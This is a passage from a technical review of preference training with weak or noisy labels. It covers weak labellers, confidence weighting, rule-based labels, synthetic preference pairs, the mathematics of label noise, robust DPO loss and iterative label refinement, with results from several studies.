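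The safer conclusion is that the weak labels matched the human ones, not that they beat them. When GPT-4 compared the generators trained on weak and human labels across 100 prompts, each won about half the time. Tao and Li also repeated the main experiment with five other random splits of the data. The averages were 4.81 for weak labels and 4.67 for human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14, so the gap is smaller than its standard error of about 0.23.

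Even a tie is surprising, because the labeller agreed with people on only 60.6% of pairs. The reason seems to be that its errors were mostly on close calls. On average, the answer it chose had a gold reward 2.27 points higher than the other answer when it agreed with people, and only 0.36 points lower when it disagreed. When Tao and Li instead flipped human labels at random until 60.6% were unchanged, the generator scored 3.91, well below the 4.84 it reached with the labeller's choices.

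The gold reward model also scored the labeller's choice higher in 44.3% of the cases where the labeller disagreed with people. Tao and Li take this as evidence that the human labels were often wrong, but one of their examples raises doubts. A user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The human judge preferred an answer that asked whether the user meant nutrients specifically, while the labeller chose a short list of vegetables. The gold reward model gave the list 6.82 and the question 3.25. The human choice may have been careless, but it may also reflect a real liking for assistants that check what the user means. A reward model trained on general preferences would count it as a mistake in either case, so these results support using weak labels for general helpfulness more than for an unusual style.

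The size of the labeller made little difference. Labellers with 1.3 and 8 billion parameters led to gold rewards of 4.78 and 4.91. GPT-4, which used written instructions and was not trained on the human pairs, led to 4.52. Training on the right preferences seems to have mattered more than general ability. But GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so a current model might do better from instructions alone.

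### Giving confident labels more weight

Since a labeller's errors are concentrated on close calls, it makes sense for those pairs to count less. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, multiply the loss on each pair by

weight = 2 × (p − 0.5)

where p is the labeller's probability that its chosen text is better. A coin-flip pair with p at 0.5 has no influence. At 0.6 the weight is 0.2, and at 0.9 it is 0.8, so the second pair counts four times as much. Unlike a confidence threshold, this rule does not require the developer to decide how many pairs to discard.

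The researchers trained the labeller on 30% of the human labels and used it to label the remaining pairs. For Anthropic's data, this meant about 10,500 to 21,000 human labels, depending on whether they used the helpfulness pairs, the harmlessness pairs or both. The table compares this method with ordinary DPO on all the human labels. It shows how often a reward model scored the generator's answer above one generated before preference training.

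| Data | 1.3-billion-parameter OPT: all human labels | Same: weighted weak labels | 7-billion-parameter Qwen: all human labels | Same: weighted weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The weighted labels did better in seven of eight comparisons. With 20% of the human labels, the method scored 70.3%, against 69.7% for full human labelling. But these are single runs, and the results do not appear very stable. The paper reports two scores for the OPT generator trained on human labels, 64.4% and 71.5%, in what appears to be the same experiment. The gap between them is larger than most of the gains in the table.

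Weighting the labels seems to work better than using the same labels unweighted. On the combined data, it raised the OPT generator from 65.9% to 69.9% and the Qwen generator from 63.2% to 75.2%. It also worked better than keeping only the most confident 30% or 40% of labels. But a confident label can still be wrong. In one pair about avoiding taxes, the labeller gave a weight of 0.9999 to the answer "You can download it from your browser", which the human had not chosen.

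The experiment closest to writing for a single audience used comments from four Reddit communities, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. A labeller trained on 30% of each community's preferences labelled the rest. When scored by a reward model for Reddit comments, the generators beat their starting versions an average of 56.6% of the time with weighted labels, 55.8% with the method of Tao and Li and 53.9% with human labels. The ordering is the same as before, but by this measure none of the methods brought the generators much closer to these readers' preferences.

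Afzali and colleagues also found that the labeller passes on the balance of its training data to the generator. When they raised the share of helpfulness pairs in that data from 50% to 80%, the generator's helpfulness score rose from 63.6% to 67.1% and its harmlessness score fell from 60.5% to 56.1%. The pairs given to the labeller to label were evenly balanced in both cases. A seed set that over-represents some topics or readers could skew the generator similarly.

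The method failed on text that the generator wrote during training (on-policy text). When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen generator wrote new pairs and the labeller labelled them, the generator scored only 55.1% on Anthropic's data. With the original pairs, it scored 73.3% in one of the paper's tables and 61.3% in another. When a ready-made reward model of the same size as the labeller labelled the new text instead, the generator scored 85.3%. The researchers say the method failed because the new text differed from the pairs the labeller had trained on, the same problem that makes a fixed discriminator less accurate as training proceeds. An outside model with broader training may therefore be most useful for labelling text unlike anything in the seed set.

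### Rules about length, readability and tone

A rule such as "prefer the longer answer" has the advantage that anyone can see what it rewards. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) uses rules based on length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary, positive tone, how many numbers a text contains, and certain words and phrases. The researchers used a small labelled sample to decide whether each rule should favour more or less of its feature. Preferred answers tended to be longer, harder to read and more positive, with less varied vocabulary.

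A program called Snorkel then combined the rules. It estimates how reliable each rule is and how much the rules overlap, then turns their votes into a probability that one text is better. On one version of UltraFeedback, the rules for length, readability and figures were right 57%, 55% and 61% of the time when they applied. If their errors were independent, a pair on which all three agreed would have the right label about 72% of the time. But the rules overlap, since a longer answer tends to contain more figures, and they often disagree or don't apply. The combined labels were right about 57% of the time.

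On Anthropic's human judgements, every common rule was right less than 55% of the time, and the combined rules were right only 53% of the time. The rules worked much better on MT-Bench, a set of about 3,300 human judgements of chatbot answers. There, preferring the longer answer was right 70% of the time and the combined rules were right 68% of the time, so adding other rules to the length rule doesn't seem to have helped.

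The researchers added the rule-based labels, starting with the most confident, to human or GPT-4 labels and trained reward models on the mixture. The scores below are F1, which is close to accuracy when each answer in a pair is equally likely to win.

| Data | Original labels | Score with those only | Best score with rule labels added | Rule labels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14,472 | 59.5 | No improvement | – |
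| Anthropic | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 1,051 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,828 | 64.3 | 64.7 | 476 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 61.3 | 63.4 | 1,890 |
| UltraFeedback, recalculated scores | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 323 |
| MT-Bench | 989 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 16,522 |

The rules helped most when there were few original labels, and usually only when rule labels were added in moderation. With 2,419 UltraFeedback labels, adding 21,242 rule labels lowered the score to 59.3, two points below the reward model trained without them. Once there are enough original labels for the reward model to learn the same patterns, the rules mainly add errors. Almost nothing about a rule has to be learned from data, so a small seed set is enough to estimate its accuracy. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, which is enough to distinguish a rule that is right 57% of the time from chance, but not one that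 is right 52% of the time.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Hauptvogel and colleagues tried several mixtures and report the one that did best on the test pairs. The MT-Bench result is the most striking, but it comes from 386 test pairs. It may also be largely due to length, since the labels came mostly from a preference for long answers, which also predicts 70% of the human choices on that dataset. A reward model trained this way would do well on the test and could still lead a generator to pad its answers.

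The rules also can't check a text's content. When one user asked for the year Nebraska joined the union, the combined rules ranked "What year?" above the correct answer, "1867". This matters less for style than for facts, and a developer who knows that an audience likes short sentences could write a useful rule that favors them. But a rule only covers a preference that the developer can already describe and measure.

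### Choosing the winner before writing the text

Instead of judging two finished texts, a developer can have a model write one text to be worse than the other. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, do this in the following steps:

1. A language model answers a prompt.
2. The program decides whether the second answer should be better or worse.
3. The model rewrites its first answer accordingly, with instructions that define qualities such as accuracy, relevance and completeness.
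4. Optionally, a model acting as judge compares the two answers, and the program discards the pair if the verdict contradicts the planned label.

For a summary, the model might make the second version worse by leaving out a main point and getting a detail wrong. Choosing the better version then doesn't require weighing one quality against another.

The team compared this with West-of-N, with asking a model to judge two ordinary answers, and with RLCD, an earlier method that uses one prompt for a good answer and another for a bad one. The table shows held-out accuracy for a small Gemini reward model on questions answered from Wikipedia passages, with about 15,000 human-labelled training pairs.

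| Source of the machine-made pairs | Machine-made pairs only | Human and machine-made pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.7% |
| Model judges two ordinary answers | 56.3% | 61.3% |
| West-of-N | 59.4% | 60.9% |
| RLCD | 60.2% | 64.1% |
| RMBoost | 61.3% | 68.0% |

Adding pairs from the first two methods to the human pairs lowered accuracy, while adding RMBoost pairs raised it by 4.3 points. RMBoost pairs also did at least as well as the others when mixed with human labels, across all three datasets and four reward models. On their own, however, they were less accurate than human labels in this test, and an early trial with seven times as many machine-made pairs as human ones worsened performance.

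The instructions account for much of the benefit. When Shen and colleagues replaced the definitions of quality with general phrases such as "good response", accuracy on the Wikipedia questions fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, the same as with human labels alone. So the useful outside information came partly from the people who wrote those definitions. Such definitions are harder to write for persuasiveness or charm than for completeness.

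A constructed pair can still be wrong or misleading. The paper describes RMBoost as exchanging errors in the labels for a difference between constructed text and ordinary text. To measure the difference, it compares how likely the second text is with and without the rewriting instructions:

weight = P(second text, given the first text, the planned label and the instructions) / P(second text, given only the prompt)

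If the instructions make a text ten times as likely as it would normally be, that text gets a weight of 10 in training, as if it were ten times as common. A weight near 1 means little distortion, and RMBoost's typical weights were closer to 1 than RLCD's.

This calculation leaves out failed rewrites. The full formula also divides by the probability that people would agree with the planned label, and the paper drops that term on the grounds that each pair can be shown in either order. But reversing the order doesn't change which text people prefer. If the model tries to make an answer worse and only 10% of people think it succeeded, the label is still wrong for most of them. Failed rewrites may be fairly common, since the optional check removed about 25% of RMBoost pairs, compared with under 5% for RLCD. The team suggests that RLCD's rate is lower because it changes only one quality at a time.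 Some of the discarded pairs may have been correctly labeled, because the judge also makes mistakes. Skipping the check lowered accuracy only slightly, from 68.0% to 67.4%.

As with West-of-N, even correct labels can teach the reward model to favour length, for example if the generating model usually makes an answer worse by deleting information. In the Wikipedia data, preferred answers tended to be longer than rejected ones with both RMBoost and RLCD, although RMBoost's length ratios were closer to those in the human pairs. More generally, the reward model learns to recognize faults that a model adds on purpose, which may differ from the weaknesses of ordinary drafts.

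A developer who has texts that the audience already admires could use them as the preferred texts and generate only a worse version of each. The team tested this with good answers from the dataset, and on two of the three datasets it was slightly more accurate than generating both texts. It also saves a step, though the process was already cheap, since making the Wikipedia pairs with GPT-4 cost about $41 at April 2024 prices.

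### Improving the generator's own drafts

In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) construct pairs in the other direction, by improving a draft. Their method, SynPO, starts with 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers instead of human preferences. They train a copy of the starting model to turn the current generator's answers into the GPT-4 Turbo ones. This improver then revises the generator's answers to new prompts. Each revised answer becomes the preferred text, and the starting model's answer to the same prompt becomes the rejected one. Using scores from a separate model, they keep only the pairs with a large enough difference in quality, then train the generator on them with a variant of DPO. They repeated this four times, with 50,000 new prompts each time.

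Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 6.6% to 34.0%, and Llama3-8B's rose from 5.4% to 32.1%. Training on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 preferences gave about 22% for both. A method in which the generator judged its own answers reached 26.1% for Mistral-7B and 24.8% for Llama3-8B.

Much of this gain came from the GPT-4 Turbo answers. Training Llama3-8B to imitate the 18,000 answers raised its score to 20.1%. Using them as the preferred texts, with the imitating model's own answers as the rejected ones, raised the score to 24.6%, by which point the model had made 72% of SynPO's total gain. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge in AlpacaEval, so the higher scores may mean that the generator became better, or just that it became more like GPT-4 Turbo.

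The aim of style infusion may be for the generator to learn to write more like a chosen source, so a developer could replace the GPT-4 Turbo answers with texts that the audience likes. The preferred texts in a seed set are less suitable, because a text can be preferred to one other text without being good.

As with the news pairs in style infusion, the preferred text always comes from the same source, so any regular feature of the improver's writing looks like a preference. Length may be one of these features. Mistral's raw win rate was 3 points below its length-controlled rate at the start and 2.4 points above it after four rounds. The scoring model removes pairs in which the revision seems no better, but it can't detect a bias it shares with the improver. Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 34.7% to 31.1%, while Llama's rose from 51.9% to 55.7%. Dong and colleagues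 suspect that Mistral's fell because its scoring model was weaker than Llama's.

### Using human checks to guide millions of labels

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project (2025) used human labels to guide model labelling on a much larger scale. Its researchers collected 40 million preference pairs and filtered them in two stages. In the first, people carefully verified a relatively small "gold" set, and language models labelled more pairs using similar human-checked examples as a guide. The team trained a reward model on the results and used its mistakes on the gold set to choose which pairs to label next. In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining pairs, and the team kept those whose labels were consistent.

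The team trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million of the pairs. Adding filtered pairs continued to improve the models, while adding unfiltered pairs helped little or not at all.

Checking against the gold set can reveal errors that all the models share, which RLTHF's search for disagreements would tend to miss. A developer with a few thousand preferences could do the same by setting some aside to test an outside labeller before using its labels. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on its accuracy would be about 4 points either way, which is precise enough to reject a poor labeller. Comparing its accuracy on pairs where the longer text won with its accuracy on the others would also reveal a strong bias towards length.

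## How much label noise can preference training tolerate?

A few hundred human labels are enough to estimate how often a weak labeller is wrong. Whether its labels are good enough to use also depends on how many there are, how large the seed set is, and whether the errors are random or systematic. For random errors, a short calculation defines dilution precisely.

### What a noisy label is worth

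The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that errors are random, that the discriminator's score is a weighted sum of text features (a linear model), and that preferences are weak, meaning people pick the better text only slightly more than half the time. A "clean" label comes from a member of the audience, so clean labels still reflect the usual disagreement between people.

Write each label as +1 if text A wins and −1 if text B wins. When the score difference d between the texts is small, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a winning probability of about 1/2 + d/4, so the average label is d/2. Random flips at rate ε change the average to

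(1 − ε) × d/2 − ε × d/2 = (1 − 2ε) × d/2

A weak label therefore carries s = 1 − 2ε times the signal of a clean one. Both kinds have a variance of about 1, because each label is +1 or −1 with nearly even odds.

Signal grows in proportion to the number of labels, but noise grows only with its square root. The signal-to-noise ratio of n clean labels is n/√n, or √n, so squaring the ratio for any mixture gives the number of clean labels it is worth. If n clean and N weak labels count equally in training,

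value of the pool = (n + sN)² / (n + N)

The best weight for each weak label is s, which gives

value of the weighted pool = n + s²N

Weak labels dilute the clean ones when the combined pool is worth less than the n clean labels alone. Pooling with equal weights helps only if 2s + s²N/n is greater than 1. At error rates up to 25%, s is at least 0.5, so pooling helps however many weak labels there are. The table shows the result for 2,000 clean labels and 20,000 weak ones.

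| Weak labels flipped | Value in clean labels, equal weights | Value in clean labels, weak labels weighted by s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14,727 | 14,800 |
| 20% | 8,909 | 9,200 |
| 30% | 4,545 | 5,200 |
| 40% | 1,636 | 2,800 |
| 50% | 182 | 2,000 |

At 40% error, the equally weighted pool is worth more than the seed set alone only if it contains more than 30,000 weak labels. Dilution is worst at 6,000 weak labels, when the pool is worth 1,280 clean ones. Weighting by s avoids dilution at any size, but the developer has to know the error rate.

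The rate at which weak labels differ from human ones overstates the error rate ε, because people also differ from each other. If two people agree on 72% of pairs and the weak labeller agrees with a person on 61%, then s is (0.61 − 0.5)/(0.72 − 0.5), or 0.5. This gives an ε of 25%, although the weak labeller disagrees with the person on 39% of pairs. The formula does not cover self-training, where the new labels repeat the discriminator's existing errors.

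### More labels do not cure a systematic error

Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but systematic errors do not. Suppose an audience cares about evidence and not about length, while a weak labeller gives length half as much weight as evidence. A discriminator trained on 2,000 human labels and 20,000 weak labels will give length about 0.45 times as much weight as evidence (0.5 × 20,000/22,000).

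If evidence and length vary independently along bell curves of the same width, this discriminator ranks 13.6% of pairs incorrectly, even without random noise. The error rate rises to 14.6% with 200,000 weak labels and 14.8% with an unlimited number, because the extra labels only make the discriminator match the labeller more closely.

This labeller ranks about 85% of pairs correctly, while an unbiased labeller that flips 30% of its labels at random ranks only 70% correctly. With enough labels, however, the unbiased one would train the better discriminator, so a single accuracy figure is a poor way to choose between labellers.

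### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random in their four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They concluded that accuracy is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped.

In their experiments, reward models trained with 30% of labels flipped kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept over 90%. These percentages make the damage look smaller than it is, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of that leaves it at 66.5%, while keeping 79% leaves it at about 55% and removes about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

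Even so, most of the losses look small compared with what the formula predicts, since it implies that a label with a 30% chance of being flipped is worth only 16% of a clean one. This is partly because the datasets were larger than necessary. On Anthropic's data, Shen and colleagues got over 95% of full-dataset accuracy with 10–25% of the pairs. At a 30% flip rate, about 160,000 pairs would still be worth around 26,000 clean ones. A seed set of 2,000 pairs would be worth only 320, so a large dataset's robustness to noise is little evidence that a small one would be robust.

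The formula is probably also too optimistic. On Anthropic's data, models lost between 7% and 21% of their best accuracy, more than the surplus of labels would suggest. One reason may be that some preferences are strong. If 95% of people prefer the same text in a pair, clean labels on that pair contain little noise, and random flips add a lot. At a 30% flip rate, a label on such a pair is worth about 3.5% of a clean one instead of 16%. Large models can also memorize individual wrong labels, which a linear model with few features cannot do.

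Accuracy also holds up because it depends only on which text scores higher. In the calculation above, random flips shrink every score difference by the factor s but do not change the order of the texts. Shen and colleagues saw this shrinkage in practice, as their models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% when they flipped more labels.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured the shrinkage on Anthropic's data. Flipping 10% of labels lowered the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter reward model by only 0.9 points. But the model's average score difference between preferred and rejected texts halved when about 16% of labels were flipped. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the difference halved at about 33%. The linear calculation predicts halving at 25%.

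Shrunken scores do not matter when a developer only uses them to pick the best of several texts, but they do matter in reinforcement learning, where the penalty for drifting from the starting model is in the same units as the score. If flipped labels shrink the scores to 40% of their original size, a penalty setting of 0.1 has the same effect as 0.25 had before, so the generator will change less. A developer could compensate by lowering the penalty.

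Randomly flipping 30% of the labels also raised the correlation between length and score in the smaller model from 0.16 to 0.29. A preference for length is easy to learn from a few thousand labels, but subtler qualities take more, so noise may obscure those first. Random label errors can thus give the discriminator a systematic bias toward longer text.

Wu then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The picks improved less over random choice as the flip rate rose, and at 50% they were no better than random. But the scores that the noisy models gave their own picks kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have mistakenly concluded that the picks were steadily improving.

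Two other studies from 2026 also found that training survives a good deal of random noise:

- *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%. For a simple choice between two texts, this would be equivalent to flipping 25% of labels, since half of the random ones would be right by luck.
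- *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 comparisons, and noise changed 33.6% of the labels. Performance followed the same mathematical trend as without noise, though the fit was slightly less tight. The theory in the paper predicts this trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* also shifted the ratings systematically, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%. This is consistent with the argument about systematic errors, because such a shift presumably changes how strong a preference appears more often than it changes the winner, and it does not favour a feature such as length.

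### When the errors are concentrated

Real labelling errors are not spread evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, although most methods for noisy labels assume uniform error rates. A dataset can therefore have a modest error rate overall and still contain a group of pairs whose labels are mostly wrong.

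In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for such groups in Anthropic's data. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, they averaged the preferred text's score minus the rejected text's score across the models, and called the result the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means that the models on average scored the rejected text higher, despite having been trained on the opposite label.

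To check whether those labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 judge pairs from the validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 weakest. In one pair near zero, a user wanted help with a running routine. One answer only asked about the kind of running and the other only asked about the kind of program, so neither was clearly better.

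The team then split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the weakest 20% did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing. The rest of the data produced useful models. Reversing the labels in the weakest 20% improved the models trained on those pairs.

Wang and colleagues trained these models on the bad pairs alone, with no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones, so their result does not conflict with the finding that reward models tolerate 30% of labels being wrong. If more than half of the labels in a group are wrong, s is negative, and training on them teaches the opposite of what people prefer. Random flips across a whole dataset never reverse the preference in this way at rates below 50%.

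For example, suppose that 80% of the labels in the worst fifth of 100,000 pairs are wrong and the labels in the other four fifths are all correct. The overall error rate is 16%, and by the formula the whole set is worth about 46,000 clean labels, the same as if the errors were scattered at random. Because the errors are concentrated, however, a developer may be able to find them. Dropping the worst fifth raises the value to 80,000, and reversing its labels raises it to about 85,000. The difference in accuracy between 46,000 and 85,000 clean labels may be small, so a model can tolerate these errors and still benefit from their removal.

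Like SeRA's selection of pairs, this correction can treat an unusual taste as an error. Wang and colleagues say that reversing labels helps only if the bad ones are identified accurately. For a seed set, asking people to judge the suspect pairs again would be safer than reversing their labels automatically.

Wu found that flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences left the reward model's preferences largely intact, while flipping the 30% with the smallest differences nearly destroyed them. This result is harder to explain, because Wang's experiments suggest that the labels on close pairs carry little information, so reversing them should not do so much damage. Tao and Li also found that a weak labeller that erred mostly on close pairs did much less harm than random flips at the same rate.

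Wu's result may differ from Tao and Li's because Wu reversed every label in the group, which gives a consistently wrong signal. A real labeller's choices on close pairs are more like coin tosses, which give hardly any signal. This doesn't explain the conflict with Wang and colleagues, which may exist because the two studies selected different kinds of pairs.

People's choices on Anthropic's pairs can be quite unstable. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 participants picked the better of two responses and then explained their choice. On four of the 20 trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. They noticed only 9% of these swaps. Their original choices also matched the dataset's labels on only 56.1% of pairs. The seed set in a real project may therefore be noisier than assumed in the calculation, particularly if it contains many close pairs.

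### Building the error rate into the loss

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, the training loss can take this into account. Let L be the usual loss for the label as given and L′ the loss for the opposite label. Label smoothing treats each label as only partly certain:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × L + ε × L′

With ε at 0.2, the loss is lowest when the model gives an 80% probability that the labelled winner is better, and it rises if the model becomes more confident. Wang and colleagues found this useful even on the strongest pairs. Without it, the training loss on those pairs quickly fell to zero as the model learned superficial patterns.

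Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, argue that smoothing leaves a bias, and they subtract the second term instead:

robust loss = ((1 − ε) × L − ε × L′) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the robust loss equals the loss that clean labels would have given. In the earlier example, a 73% prediction had a loss of 0.31 for a correct label and 1.31 for a wrong one. With ε at 0.2, the robust losses are about −0.02 and 1.65. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, which is again about 0.31.

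The correction removes the average effect of the noise, but it cannot recover the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO with noisy labels needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO with clean ones. That is about six times as many at a 30% error rate and 25 times as many at 40%. This matches the simpler calculation, in which each noisy label is worth s².

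They tested the method on film reviews, training GPT-2 to continue them in a positive tone. The training set had 10,000 pairs with clear differences in sentiment, and they flipped 40% of the labels. A sentiment classifier then scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Clean labels | 40% flipped, no correction | 40% flipped, label smoothing | 40% flipped, robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
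| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Label smoothing made DPO worse, probably because it weakens a signal that the flips have already weakened. With 40% of labels flipped, the better text is still labeled as preferred in 60% of pairs. Smoothing lowers the model's target from 60% to 52%, so training pushes the generator only slightly toward the better text. The robust loss restores the full preference. However, sentiment is easy to learn, and a subtler style might need more than these 10,000 noisy labels, which by the formula are still equivalent to 400 clean ones.

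The true error rate in Anthropic's data is unknown, so the researchers tried four values from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best for robust DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, against 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for DPO with label smoothing. They also used 0.1 for label smoothing without tuning it separately, so the comparison somewhat favours their own method.

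Overestimating the error rate is riskier than underestimating it. If the true rate is 10% and the developer enters 20%, the robust loss on a pair where everyone agrees averages about 1.17 × L − 0.17 × L′. Because L′ has no upper limit, training can keep lowering this average without bound by making the model more confident. If the true rate is 20% and the developer enters 10%, the model just ends up less confident than it should be.

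The robust loss may also be the wrong choice for a discriminator when clean and weak labels are mixed. In the linear illustration, it multiplies both the signal and the noise from each weak label by 1/s. With 20,000 weak labels at a 30% error rate, this makes the combined pool equivalent to about 3,800 clean labels, compared with 4,545 without any correction. Smoothing the weak labels is equivalent to weighting them by s, which gives the full 5,200. Smoothing does badly when the size of the score differences matters, as in DPO, but here only the order of the scores matters.

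Neither correction removes systematic error, because the error rate doesn't show which texts the labeller gets wrong. If a labeller consistently rewards length, the robust loss strengthens the preference for length along with the real one, and smoothing weakens both.

### Using comparisons to correct the examples

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied training in which both the example answers and the comparisons are unreliable. In the main experiments, a small model wrote the answers used to train a larger one, and a classifier based on the same small model then compared the larger model's outputs. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. The errors were systematic because they came from weaknesses in the small model, such as faulty reasoning.

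After learning to imitate the unreliable answers, the larger model performed better than the small model that wrote them. Further training with DPO on the unreliable comparisons improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. DPO did help when the researchers used correct comparisons instead, so errors in the comparisons were a large part of the problem.

A weak penalty for drifting from the starting model worked best when the comparisons were correct, but when they were unreliable, it let the model exploit the classifier's mistakes. A strong penalty prevented this, but it also prevented the large changes the model needed to unlearn the errors in its original training examples.

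Ye and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to improve the examples, in a process they call iterative label refinement:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the other half.
3. Compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing one if the new one wins. In the simulations, each round replaced at most 15% of the examples, starting with the most confident verdicts.
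4. Train a new model from scratch on the revised examples.

The table shows the share of mathematics problems that the larger model solved. It includes the two corrected versions of DPO.

| Method | After round 1 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.9% |

Ye and colleagues report that robust DPO was slightly worse than ordinary DPO in all four rounds. Smoothing slowed the decline but did not produce a gain. Discarding doubtful comparisons helped more. In a separate test of one round of DPO, the model solved 36% of problems when trained on the most confident 15% of comparisons and 32% when trained on all of them.

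Refinement probably tolerates errors better because each mistake does limited damage. A wrong comparison puts one worse answer into the training examples, while DPO can keep pushing the model towards whatever the classifier overrates. Retraining from scratch also keeps changes to the model from building up across rounds. Replacing examples with new answers without comparing the two made performance worse on every task, so the comparisons were still necessary.

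Ye and colleagues reason that the examples will improve as long as the annotator picks the better answer more than half the time. That is true only if the new answers are at least as good as the old ones overall. If the new answer is better on 100 questions and the old one on 200, an annotator who is right 60% of the time will accept 60 improvements but also 80 changes for the worse.

The researchers also ran a version with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and human workers under time pressure. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 example answers and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another chose the model's correct explanation to replace it. Over two rounds, refinement improved the model more than DPO did, as judged by GPT-4o.

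This study is weaker evidence about noisy comparisons than the simulations because its results looked most like those with unreliable examples and reliable comparisons. The researchers suggest that comparing the answers was fairly easy, even in a hurry. They also did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

For a style project, refinement would use the discriminator to choose which texts the generator imitates, much as style infusion did with news sentences. The comparison would be stricter, because a new text would have to score higher than the existing answer to the same prompt. The generator would still learn the discriminator's systematic errors, though probably more slowly than under DPO.

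## Does adding weak labels beat using the human labels alone?

Weak labels are worth adding to a seed set of human labels only if they beat training on the seed set alone. Many studies omit this comparison and measure weak labels against other weak labels or a fully human-labelled dataset. Two studies from autumn 2026 include it. Driss and colleagues started from 45,000 human labels. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) started from about 3,900, which is closer to a typical seed set.

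### Pooling human votes with a model's choices

Driss and colleagues trained three reward models, each based on a Qwen language model with half a billion parameters. They trained the first on 45,000 votes by Arena visitors, the second on Gemini 3 Flash's choices for 110,000 other pairs, and the third on both. They tested each model on 547 votes about specialist prompts, measuring average Bradley–Terry loss instead of accuracy. Lower losses are better, and guessing gives 0.69.

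When every label counted equally, the model trained on the votes alone did best. Training on Gemini's labels alone worked poorly, and adding them to the votes did not help. The researchers then learned a weight for each pair from a separate set of trusted votes. With these weights, the model trained on Gemini's labels alone came much closer to the one trained on the votes alone, and the model trained on both did best.

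The pooling formula gives a similar result. Gemini agreed with the Arena votes on 68.1% of pairs. If its disagreements were random errors in otherwise clean labels, each of its labels would carry 0.36 times the signal of a vote. The equally weighted mixture would then be worth about 46,500 votes, only 3% more than the original 45,000, and an ideally weighted mixture would be worth about 59,400, or 32% more.

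This match is probably partly luck, because the votes are noisy too. If two Arena visitors would agree on 72% of pairs, Gemini's 68.1% agreement with the votes means that a Gemini label carries about 0.82 times the signal of a vote. The mixture would then be worth nearly 120,000 votes with or without ideal weights, so equal pooling should have helped a great deal. Since it did not, Gemini's errors were probably partly systematic.

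Another possible reason is that the test measured loss, which depends on the probabilities a model gives as well as how it ranks the texts. Suppose people choose text A over text B 60% of the time and Gemini always chooses A. A reward model that learns from Gemini may give A a 90% chance of winning, for an average loss of 0.98 on human votes. A model that gives A a 60% chance has a loss of 0.67, although both models rank the texts the same way. Gemini's labels may therefore have worsened the model's probabilities more than its ranking.

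### How a small trusted set decides the weights

The trusted set contained 3,000 votes on specialist prompts like those in the test. The weighting method works as follows:

1. Every training pair starts with a weight of 1.
2. The reward model trains for part of a run, typically a tenth, with each pair's loss multiplied by its weight.
3. The program calculates how the loss on the trusted set would have changed if each pair had weighed slightly more.
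4. It lowers the weights of pairs that would have raised this loss and raises the weights of pairs that would have reduced it. No weight can fall below zero.
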